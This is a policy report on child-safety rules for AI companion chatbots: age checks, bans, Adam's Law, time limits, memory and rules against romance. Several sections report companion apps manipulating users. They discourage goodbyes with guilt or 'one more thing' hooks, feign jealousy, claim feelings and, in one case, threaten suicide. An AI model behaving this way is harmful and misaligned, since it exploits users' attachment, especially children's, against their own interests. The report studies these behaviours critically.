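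ChatGPT predicts users' ages from their behaviour. The signals include how long the account has existed and the times of day when the user is active, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the technology-policy think tank ITIF. Users classified as minors get a version with more filters, and adults misclassified as minors can leave that version by taking a selfie. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

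ITIF cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a large company that estimates age from faces. According to Yoti's white papers, this is the share of these teenagers it estimated to be under 25, not under 18. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST tested six age-estimation algorithms on visa and other official photographs. The best was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best algorithm a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women.

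In age estimation, the choice of cut-off age matters as much as the software. If estimates are off by 1.5 years on average and the errors follow a bell curve, an operator that admits anyone estimated to be 18 or over will let in about 40% of people aged seventeen and a half, but fewer than 1% of those aged thirteen and a half. Raising the cut-off to 25 stops nearly all teenagers, but it also turns away about 97% of people aged twenty-one and a half, who then need a document to prove their age.

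Users can also fool face checks. In July 2025, British users got past the one on the chat service Discord by showing the camera a video game character. Identity documents are harder to fake, but collecting them is riskier. A few months later, Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

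### Counting the misplaced users

A hypothetical product with 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, illustrates the scale of such errors. The operator can set its age-prediction model to be lenient or cautious. The lenient setting mistakes 12% of children for adults, the rate reported for ChatGPT. The other rates are assumptions.

| | Lenient: misses 12% of children, flags 2% of adults | Cautious: misses 4% of children, flags 10% of adults |
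|---|---|---|
| Children the operator treats as adults | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Adults the operator treats as children | 1.8 million | 9 million |
| Share of "child" accounts that belong to adults | 17% | 48% |

The cautious setting protects another 800,000 children but inconveniences another 7.2 million adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to adults who are mistaken for children. Losing an hour of chat in the evening is a minor inconvenience, but having to upload a passport or losing a companion of several years is much more serious. The operator could reduce the harm by letting adults correct the mistake with a selfie, although most of the younger ones would still fail a check with a cut-off of 25.

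The model is more likely to miss children who have studied how to pass as adults, and these children may be the most attached to the product.

### Exclusion

The first of the three main policies is for operators to keep children off companion products altogether. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would make this a federal rule. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

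The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would require every user of an "AI companion" to have an account. On the day the law took effect, operators would have to freeze existing accounts until the holders proved that they were adults. A typed birth date would not be enough on its own. Operators could accept identity documents, bank records, or device or app-store accounts based on a verified document, or use any other commercially reasonable method. They would have to re-verify users periodically and could pay up to $250,000 for each violation. The bill has no exception for children whose parents approve.

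Hawley's original bill required age verification for every AI chatbot. The committee limited the requirement to companions, which it defined as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. A companion must also show persistent affection, engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or have a lasting persona presented as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

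The last phrase could cover much more than Replika. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about a painful break-up and gets a sympathetic answer, a prosecutor might call that a simulated emotional interaction. An operator that wanted to keep teenage customers could make its assistant colder or have it change the subject when a child mentions feelings, which would hurt children in crisis the most.

The Senate does not seem to have voted on the GUARD Act, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November senators were relying on the annual defence bill to pass a different measure, which would let victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms.

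The House took another course in June, when it passed a package of children's online-safety bills by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). ITIF notes that the package includes crisis referrals for chatbot users and public education about chatbots. A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

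### The case for a ban

Claypool (2026) wrote *Counterfeit Companionship* for the consumer group Public Citizen, which supports the GUARD Act. He writes that the risks make companion chatbots "unsafe and defective, especially for children and adolescents". He argues that loneliness normally pushes people to look for company, and that a product that soothes the feeling can remove that push while leaving them as isolated as before. At the committee vote, Hawley read out testimonials from bereaved families and then said, "This should not happen in the United States of America," according to Medill (2026), a student news service.

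Claypool's best evidence comes from a product that already had the child's age. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in which a Meta chatbot engaged in sexual role-play with an account registered to a 13-year-old and suggested ways to hide it from the parents. A Meta employee had warned colleagues that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts "even if you tell the AI you are 13". If operators cannot make a model follow its rules with a user they know is a child, protections for children will do little, and keeping children off the product is safer.

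The evidence on loneliness is weaker. Claypool cites a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more. He also acknowledges a survey of about 1,000 student users of Replika, in which 3% credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. That is only about 30 people, all at college and all self-reporting, but a ban would presumably deprive some younger users of the same help.

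The Meta evidence is harder to answer, and it justifies excluding children from products built around romance or sex, where the prohibited behaviour is what the operator sells. For other products, a ban doesn't remove the problem, because a teenager who cannot use a companion will probably confide in a general assistant, which must still behave well with children. A ban also depends on the age check, and a child who gets past it uses the adult version, with no linked parent for the operator to alert.

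Public Citizen's model law is called a ban, but it has much in common with rival proposals. It would keep minors away from "human-like" features such as claims to have emotions, invitations to emotional attachment and excessive praise, but allow ordinary politeness and generic encouragement. Adam's Law restricts much of the same behaviour. The main difference is that Adam's Law requires operators to stop the behaviour towards children, while Public Citizen's law would require them to keep children away from any product that behaves that way.

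### Character.AI and the teenagers it excluded

Character.AI is the largest companion company to have tried to keep children out. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company had presented its platform as safe for users aged 13 and up. In October 2025, facing several lawsuits, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it capped their chats at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap in stages. The ban applied only to open-ended chat, and teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company identified under-18s by combining its own age-prediction model with outside checks.

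The company said that less than 10% of its users were under 18. Claypool reports 20 million monthly users, so that would mean up to 2 million teenagers. The true number may have been higher, because the company relied on the ages users declared.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how many of these teenagers passed as adults and stayed, how many moved to another companion chatbot, or whether the rest felt better or worse after a few months. Losing access distressed some of them, but distress in the first weeks does not show whether the ban helped or harmed them in the end.

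Teenagers had many other chatbots to move to. Claypool cites a count of at least 337 companion products earning revenue worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025. Teenagers who moved to ChatGPT may have ended up safer, since general assistants seem to handle crises better than companion products do, but those who moved to an obscure app with no moderators probably did not.

Evidence from other age restrictions suggests that many users switch to services that don't comply. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) found that after American states introduced age checks for pornography, searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%. Searches for its main non-compliant rival rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by 24%. The data don't distinguish children from adults who dislike showing identification,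 and a companion that knows its user is harder to replace than a video site. Still, restricting only the best-known companies would probably lead some children to use worse ones.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and does not single out the loss of teenage users. The platform remains open while the company seeks a buyer. If it finds none, the platform will close and adult users will also have to find other companions.

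### Admission with special protections

The second policy admits children but gives them a different product. Under Adam's Law, an operator that admits children must restrict what the chatbot may say to them, change their default settings and keep a crisis protocol. Several federal bills take a similar approach. One, from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Meta's policy falls between excluding and admitting children, since it bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

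OpenAI, which backed Adam's Law, had written in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) that "minors need significant protection" and that it would put their safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. When unsure of someone's age, it would default to the under-18 version. This is a sensible rule if that version is still useful, because an adult given it by mistake then loses little.

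Common Sense Media also backed the law, although its risk assessment had concluded in April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions. Someone who thinks companions are bad for children can still prefer enforceable rules to a ban that the governor has already vetoed.

The main advantage of admitting children rather than banning them is that they have less reason to lie about their age. A 14-year-old who gives her real age keeps access to the chatbot, which she would lose under a ban. The operator can then link her account to a parent's, remove romantic content and send her to a helpline suited to her age.

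Public Citizen replies that the special version may not work, and the disputed test of OpenAI's parental alerts gives this some support. Rules for admitting children also cover only the products that lawmakers include. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to word state laws to exempt some of their key products. The case for admitting children therefore depends on outside tests of what a child's account does, and operators should have to pass these tests before they admit children.

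### The case against checking everyone

ITIF opposes both bans and universal age checks. It argues that a ban "would cut youth off from the 24/7 support" that safe chatbots can provide, including when no trusted adult is available. Universal checks burden adults who lack identity documents or want to stay anonymous, and children get round the checks anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the GUARD Act "a surveillance mandate disguised as child safety". The surveillance objection is especially strong for companion chatbots, because linking someone's name to months of confessions reveals far more about them than linking it to a shopping account.

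Both groups also see a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025, but it relied on the states' power to keep sexual material from children. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A ban on friendly conversation looks closer to the games law, although courts have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech.

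ITIF would instead have Congress require operating systems to offer a "trustworthy child flag". A parent would set it once per device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Parents would then use controls to decide what their child may do. This avoids collecting adults' documents and leaves decisions to parents, who know their children better than a legislature does.

However, the system treats a child without a flag as an adult, so it doesn't protect children whose parents never set one. Claypool cites a survey in which 66% of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI. The children with the least supervision, who arguably need built-in protection most, would get the adult product. ITIF's point about support at all hours also assumes that the chatbot is safe, but ITIF objects to several rules meant to make chatbots safer, such as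 limits on sycophancy.

The privacy argument is strong against collecting identity documents from everyone, but weaker against an age band that a phone sends without a name.

### Adam's Law and the choice to protect everyone

Adam's Law lets operators choose between checking age and treating every user as a child. According to the text on GovBuddy, an operator that checks age must first use the age signal that operating systems and app stores must provide under another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Whoever sets up the device enters the user's age, without needing a document. If the signal does not settle the user's age, the operator must rely on a reasonable determination that the user is not a minor, as required by a separate law on addictive social media feeds.

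An operator that does not check age must give every user the protections meant for children. The time limits and other default settings must stay on unless the operator has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". This makes the age check voluntary in practice, since adults who want longer sessions can prove their age and everyone else can stay anonymous.

The policies treat the same people quite differently:

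| User | GUARD Act | Adam's Law, checking age | Adam's Law, protecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old whom the operator recognises as a child | No companion | Child protections, if the operator admits children | Child protections |
| A 15-year-old who passes as an adult | Adult version | Adult version | Mostly child protections, though the defaults may come off |
| An adult who will not prove their age | No companion | Possibly the child version | Child protections |

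An operator has to identify which users are children unless it gives everyone the protections meant for children. Protecting everyone also helps vulnerable adults, because the rules against a chatbot claiming to be sentient or encouraging emotional reliance then apply to them.

One objection to this policy is that it treats adults like children. Proof of age lifts the default settings, but the law seems to keep the rules on behaviour in place for every user, including the rule against expressing romantic interest. A company that sells romantic companions to adults therefore cannot realistically choose this option and will have to check ages. For a general assistant, this looks like the best of the three policies, since few people need it to flirt. Products built around romance should exclude children and verify age properly, because a mistake there exposes a child to everything the law is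 meant to prevent.

An operator that bars children must still establish users' ages and publish a description of its method. Writing "adults only" in its terms of service is not enough. The duty to choose seems to begin on 1 January 2027, six months before the protections, because lawmakers postponed the other sections but not this one. Enforcement is modest. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a family cannot sue over a faulty age check alone.

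### Rules in Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Australia mainly restricts what chatbots may show children, rather than whether children may use them. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner have required age assurance on companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit material, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Breaches can cost up to A$49.5 million. An operator can avoid the age check by preventing its chatbot from producing such material for any user. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, does not cover stand-alone chatbots because it applies to services where people interact with one another. Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the ban's first weeks, but that figure does not show how many children opened new ones.

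The UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share characters with one another, but a companion chatbot that does none of these things can fall outside it. Since July 2025 the Act has required services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use "highly effective" age assurance, and Ofcom does not accept users' own statements of their age. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, and it then consulted on further limits on children's use of chatbots. Rules on illegal content would still leave out much of what worries parents, since it is generally legal for a chatbot to profess love or encourage dependence.

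The European Union has no minimum age for companion chatbots. Its AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways that cause significant harm, and since August 2026 it has required chatbots to make clear that they are machines. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent.

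Italy has gone further than the EU as a whole. A 2025 law requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI. That year, the Italian data protection authority also fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because the company had no working age check.

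## Limits on time, memory and intimacy

Operators that let children use their chatbots will have to limit how long a child can chat, what the chatbot remembers and how affectionately it behaves. Because these limits apply from the first conversation, before any sign of a crisis, they can protect children whom a crisis detector would miss. They also restrict many children who were never at risk.

### The time limits

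By default, Adam's Law limits a child to one hour in "a single continuous usage session" and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, according to the text on GovBuddy. Only a parent with a linked account can change these limits.

The law does not specify how long a child must stay away before starting a new session, so a five-minute gap might be enough. Each operator counts only the time on its own products, so a child who has used up two hours with one company can move to another. Time spent on homework also seems to count toward the limit, because a general assistant probably qualifies as a companion chatbot under the law. A 15-year-old who spends two hours on a history essay with ChatGPT may have no time left to talk to it about a bad day.

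SB 243 is much less restrictive. ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, "at least every three hours" of a continuing conversation, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Users can then continue chatting. Adam's Law also requires "usage reminders", but without a fixed interval.

In the gap between the two laws, from 1 January to 1 July 2027, neither is likely to require operators to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material or to remind a child to take a break. Operators must still disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Companies that already show the break reminder have little reason to remove it for six months, but a new product could launch without one.

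### Whether breaks and caps work

No published trial seems to have tested a break reminder or a time cap on a companion chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from studies of gambling, phones and video games.

Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine before and after the site added a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive games. With the message, about nine times as many gamblers stopped at that point, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw it. A dismissible reminder seems to stop very few people.

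Limits work better when people choose them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave American adults a tool for setting daily limits on their own phone apps, and use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. After TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, which they could override with a passcode, their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal figures that NPR reported in 2024.

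Adam's Law is stricter because the child cannot override the limit. China tried something similar in 2019, when it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. They could not see players' ages, so they might have missed a reduction among children. But children may also have avoided the limit by borrowing adults' accounts, which would help explain the result.

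Even a time cap that works is useful only if less time makes children better off. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Heavier users were lonelier and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the participants chose how long to chat, so these results cannot establish whether less time would make children better off.

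The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the study's preregistered questions, which concern voice and topic, not time. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Participants' low use is an even bigger problem for justifying the Californian limits with this study. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, less than a quarter of the two-hour daily limit. The study therefore cannot show whether two hours is too long for an adult, and it included no children.

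The one-hour and two-hour limits are therefore judgement calls. The session limit has the better rationale, because safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations and a new chat starts without the accumulated text. The daily limit mainly protects sleep, schoolwork and time with other people, which are sensible aims but do not justify a particular number.

### The case against time limits

ITIF calls government time caps "a blunt mandate that undermines parental authority". It says caps create compliance costs, make operators rely more on age checks, and are based on the assumption that chatbots are addictive, which it says research does not support. It expects First Amendment lawsuits, because a cap restricts access to speech, and predicts that children will get around the caps by using second accounts or borrowing a friend's.

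The argument about parents is weaker against Adam's Law than against a fixed cap, because the law gives parents time controls, as ITIF wants operators to do, though it starts from a strict setting. A limit also doesn't have to assume addiction, just as a bedtime doesn't assume that books are addictive. The prediction about evasion is more convincing, given what happened with games in China. The free-speech objection is as unsettled for time limits as it is for bans.

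ITIF's point that chatbots offer support at any hour is the hardest to answer. Suppose a 16-year-old boy has no friends he trusts and parents who would be angry to learn he is struggling. He has not linked his account to theirs, so nobody can change his limits. He uses up his two-hour daily limit on homework with a general assistant. At 11 p.m. he has a panic attack, opens the app and finds himself locked out until tomorrow. If the operator resets the limit at midnight, he would have had another two hours available if the attack had come an hour later.

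Supporters of the limit could reply that he should be asleep, that the 988 line is open all night, and that an always-available chatbot gives him less reason to confide in a person. On most nights those are good reasons. But many people in distress will not call a helpline, and locking him out of the chatbot does not help him sleep. He may instead open another company's chatbot, which may be worse.

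A time limit could cut off a child who needs help. The operator could solve most of this problem by ending ordinary chat at the limit but letting a child who needs help back in. The chatbot would then keep to simple crisis support, such as breathing slowly, and work out with the child whom to talk to in the morning. Some teenagers would pretend to be upset to get more time, but such a limited conversation would give them little reason to.

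Adam's Law has no explicit exception of this kind. It requires "timely in-service support" as part of the crisis protocol, and an operator could argue that a safety-only chat falls under that duty. But a panic attack without suicidal thoughts may not qualify, so lawmakers should write the exception into the law. Without it, the limit could be most harmful to children who have little support.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

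Such a reminder could prevent a child from mistaking a chatbot for a person, interrupt an absorbing conversation, or weaken an emotional bond. The first aim is the easiest to defend, especially for young children, and a clear notice at the start may achieve it.

Adam's Law requires operators to repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format suited to a child, but does not specify how often or how prominently. California's requirements for social media warnings are much more exact. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that after three hours of use, a warning must cover at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, and then reappear at least hourly. Under an early draft of SB 243, every chatbot user, child or adult, would have seen a reminder at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to the Assembly Committee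 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The main objection is that users already know the chatbot is not a person. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites decades of research in which people formed bonds with media characters and machines they knew were not real people. In the paper's own study, 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, they began to see it more as they saw their own companions. They may have carried over habits from those companions, but the result suggests that attachment does not depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person.

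Some users do seem less certain. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One man said he knew his companion was virtual but still felt she existed. Another participant's companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth", and a third concluded that hers "probably really did love me". A notice might help these users, but it would be better for the operator to stop the companion from making such claims.

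Users may also disregard a notice because it comes from the company. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied Reddit posts about losing a companion. Many posters thought of the companion as separate from the platform, and some described the platform as an enemy that was hurting the companion. Someone who thinks this way could see a banner as interference by the company and believe the companion instead. The companion should therefore say in its own words that it is software.

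Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also hurt lonely people. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel even more alone when reminded. No experiment seems to have measured this, but it is plausible. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who missed an AI boyfriend when offline, then felt bad during chats "because they're fake". This user already knew the truth, and knowing it was painful but did not end the attachment.

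An operator can reduce that risk by holding timed notices until a natural break in the conversation. If a girl has just described her mother's death, a banner saying the chatbot is an AI is cruel and gives her no new information. The chatbot should say that it is an AI at the start, whenever a child asks, and whenever a child seems confused about it.

### Memory and notifications

Persistent memory can carry a harmful idea from one chat into another, even when the user has moved on to a different subject:

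1. On Monday a 15-year-old tells her companion that her friends would be happier without her. The software saves a note that she feels like a burden to them.
2. On Wednesday she asks what to wear to a party. The software looks for notes about her friends and adds Monday's to the prompt.
3. The model treats the worry as background, and suggests that a quiet night in might be easier.
4. She stays at home. The software saves a second note, which records that she avoids parties because her friends don't want her there.

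The second note describes an idea as her own belief, although the model helped to produce it. The following week, any mention of her friends may cause the chatbot to retrieve both notes. Without memory, the chatbot would probably have just answered a question about clothes.

Adam's Law requires persistent memory to be off by default for children under 16. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator can apparently leave it on if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from using memory to recall or extend earlier conversations on high-risk topics. Such a control would have kept Monday's note out of Wednesday's prompt if the operator had classed feeling like a burden as a high-risk topic.

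These older teenagers can also reopen saved chats. The law does not count this as memory unless the operator uses the chats to build a lasting profile. But a reopened chat can be riskier than a note because the model processes the whole harmful conversation, including its own earlier replies, so operators should apply the same controls to reopened chats.

Turning memory off has drawbacks. A boy whose brother has died would have to explain the death again every time he wanted to talk about him. The chatbot may also suggest he talk to an aunt he has already said he is afraid of. Chen and Hiniker's participants valued being remembered. One felt her companion genuinely cared when it mentioned a small detail from days earlier, and another said hers became more endearing as it learned about her. Their accounts also show why memory strengthens attachment, so an operator cannot easily remove that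 risk without losing the comfort.

A middle course would let the child see and delete each note, and would keep facts such as a brother's death but discard the chatbot's interpretations. When memory is off, the law still lets operators use safety information and information about "user preferences". The preferences exception is useful for a child who needs short sentences, but an operator could stretch it to cover a preference for being called "my love".

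Push notifications, which are also off by default, let a companion message users after they have left. Chen and Hiniker describe a woman whose AI companion messaged her when she visited her boyfriend's city, asking why she was with someone else and claiming "I could be better". A child who has managed to put the phone down should not have to resist such messages.

The default also blocks helpful messages, such as one the morning after a crisis asking whether the child managed to speak to anyone. Letters to former psychiatric patients have shown some promise in preventing suicide, so this loss could matter. A narrow exception for safety messages in a neutral voice would be reasonable if the operator sent them only with the child's agreement and never used them to restart an ordinary chat.

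### Romance, claims of feeling and flattery

Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures against several kinds of relational behaviour toward children. The examples in this table are interpretations, since no court has applied the rules yet.

| What the chatbot must not do | Probably a breach | Probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Express or simulate romantic interest | Telling a child it has a crush on them | Explaining how to ask someone out |
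| Claim to be conscious or capable of emotion | "I was miserable while you were at school" | "That sounds like a miserable day" |
| Claim a special understanding of the child | "Nobody gets you the way I do" | "You said earlier that crowds tire you out" |
| Encourage reliance on it for emotional support | "You don't need them, you have me" | Listening, then asking who else could help |
| Praise out of proportion to the context | Calling a routine answer brilliant | Pointing out what has improved in an essay |
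| Ask for money to keep the relationship going | "If you love me, you'll upgrade" | An ordinary screen with subscription prices |

A child may also be the one to start a romance. If a 14-year-old writes "I love you", the operator has not broken the rule. It would break the rule if the chatbot played along, even in a role-play, because the rule covers simulated romantic interest. A stock refusal could humiliate the child. The chatbot could instead explain kindly that it is a program and cannot love anyone, then ask what the child has liked about the conversations.

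The case for banning romance is clear, but other relationships with a chatbot also cause problems. Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of behavioural addiction in 8,207 interactions with AI companions, taken from Reddit posts. Romantic partners were often associated with managing moods and with strong attachment, but disruption to daily life was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). The researchers inferred these signs from what people wrote and diagnosed nobody, and people whose lives are already disrupted may look for a coach. Still, an operator that removed only romance would leave much of the dependence in place.

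Operators might overreact to these rules by making a chatbot avoid feelings altogether, but the randomised part of the OpenAI and MIT study gives some reason not to. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. The adjustment makes these comparisons less reliable, because the assigned topic itself affected how long people chatted, but they do not suggest that keeping to non-personal topics prevents dependence.

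ITIF objects that nobody can define sycophancy well enough to ban it, because users disagree about where politeness becomes flattery. It adds that users like affirming replies. ITIF was responding to an earlier version of the bill, which referred to "excessively sycophantic" responses. The final wording covers praise or flattery disproportionate to the context, which is somewhat easier to apply. Users' preferences are a weak defence when the users are children and the replies may give them bad advice.

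A more serious weakness is that the rule covers praise but not agreement. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion would always tell her she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. It could do this without praising her. A child in conflict with a friend needs a chatbot that sometimes asks what the friend would say.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

The rule in Adam's Law against discouraging breaks also covers suggesting that a child needs to return often. There is good evidence that companion chatbots discourage adults from leaving.

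In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used a language model to play the user in 200 chats with each of six popular companion apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers classified the app's reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

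The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly gave each person one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
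| The companion says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The companion complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The companion pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| The companion wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the continued conversations the researchers sampled, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one reassured the companion that it had been "more than enough". In a later experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to prolong conversations may lose customers.

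An extra minute or so does an adult little harm, but these people had known the chatbot for only a quarter of an hour, and leaving may be much harder after months. Chen and Hiniker report companions that acted jealous, repeatedly asked whether the user really loved them, or ended nearly every reply with a question. One threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. Another would start arguments and block the user, who used up her free messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more. The sample was small, and some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, so we can't tell from these stories how common such behaviour is.

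Neither study shows that a company wrote these lines deliberately. Models learn how people say goodbye from novels and real conversations, and users create many of the characters themselves. The companion that threatened suicide was based on a book character with a mental illness. An operator is still responsible for what its product does to a child. The result for Flourish suggests that a companion can let users end a conversation when they want to.

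The most effective reply in the experiment, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," may also be the hardest for the law to cover. It does not openly discourage a break, and only 4.1% of the sampled conversations that followed it contained a negative reaction. An operator should still treat it as a breach, because it keeps a child talking after they have said goodbye. The simplest rule is for the chatbot to say goodbye when the user does, unless there is a sign of danger.

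These rules protect only children, unless an operator chooses to treat every user as a child. Letting people leave is one of the few protections that should also apply to adults, because competent adults who want to stay lose nothing by it. Even ITIF, which opposes most limits, describes a companion that becomes "sad" when a user doesn't log in as a negative use of the technology, though it would leave the remedy to parental controls.

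### Ending the relationship safely

Operators also end these relationships when they close a product, change a model or exclude a group of users, and the users may grieve. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that people organised digital funerals when the app Soulmate shut down in 2023. They support the removal of teenagers from Character.AI's open-ended chat but note that some users described the change as "absolute hell".

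Poonsiriwong and colleagues searched five Reddit communities to find out what makes the end of a relationship with a companion chatbot worse, and analysed about 800 posts in detail. People who described the companion in human terms expressed more intense grief. Those who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it, for example by copying old conversations into another chatbot. One user called this an addiction to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who chose to end the relationship themselves were more likely to move on.

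That last finding does not prove that choice brings closure, because people who decide to leave may already be less attached or have more support. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since its summary of common patterns lists repeated attempts at repair for user-chosen endings too. The finding about uncertainty is more useful to operators, because people who cannot tell whether the companion is gone for good have reason to keep trying to bring it back.

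Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles:

- give the user a clear ending, and let them choose it where possible;
- make room for mourning, but also turn attention to what comes next;
- treat role-play as practice for human relationships, and mark it plainly as fiction;
- direct the user toward other people instead of another chatbot.

In their mock-ups, the companion is a cloud, a form that people expect to be temporary. After the user has contacted a friend, the cloud suggests that it may be time to finish and lists what the user has learned. Nobody has tested whether this helps. A farewell speech could deepen the user's attachment, particularly if the companion sounds sorry to go, and a teenager might find it embarrassing. The plainer parts of the advice seem safer, such as giving notice, stating that the change is permanent, and suggesting someone to talk to.

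The same principles apply on a small scale to the daily time limit. The operator should warn the child ten minutes before the limit and let the last exchange finish, so that the chat doesn't stop in the middle of a sentence. The warning should say when the child can come back, and the companion should not plead for more time.

Adam's Law could itself cause many abrupt endings. On 1 July 2027, a 15-year-old who has had an AI boyfriend for a year may find that the chatbot no longer draws on their past conversations or says it loves her. The app will still open and the character may have the same name, so she may be unsure whether the change is permanent. Similar uncertainty kept people on Reddit trying to repair their companions. The law does not require operators to give advance notice. They should tell children and linked parents weeks ahead what will change and that it is permanent, reduce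 the romance gradually, and let the child save a copy of the old conversations. They should also stop offering romantic companions to children now, so that fewer children are affected in July 2027.

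## How protections are tested, audited and measured

To find out whether a safeguard works, someone has to answer three separate questions:

- **Behaviour.** Does the chatbot respond as the operator intended?
- **Compliance.** Does the operator do what the law and its own policy require?
- **Outcomes.** Are users better off?

Tests of a chatbot's behaviour, audits of its operator's compliance and measurements of users' outcomes can give different results. A chatbot may refer every suicidal user to a helpline while the operator's staff ignore the alerts that their policy tells them to read. An operator may also follow its policy fully and help nobody, because the users it refers never call. Researchers have learned a good deal about chatbots' behaviour, mostly from simulated conversations, but hardly anyone has measured outcomes for users. California will soon require evidence of compliance.

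### Companion products and general assistants

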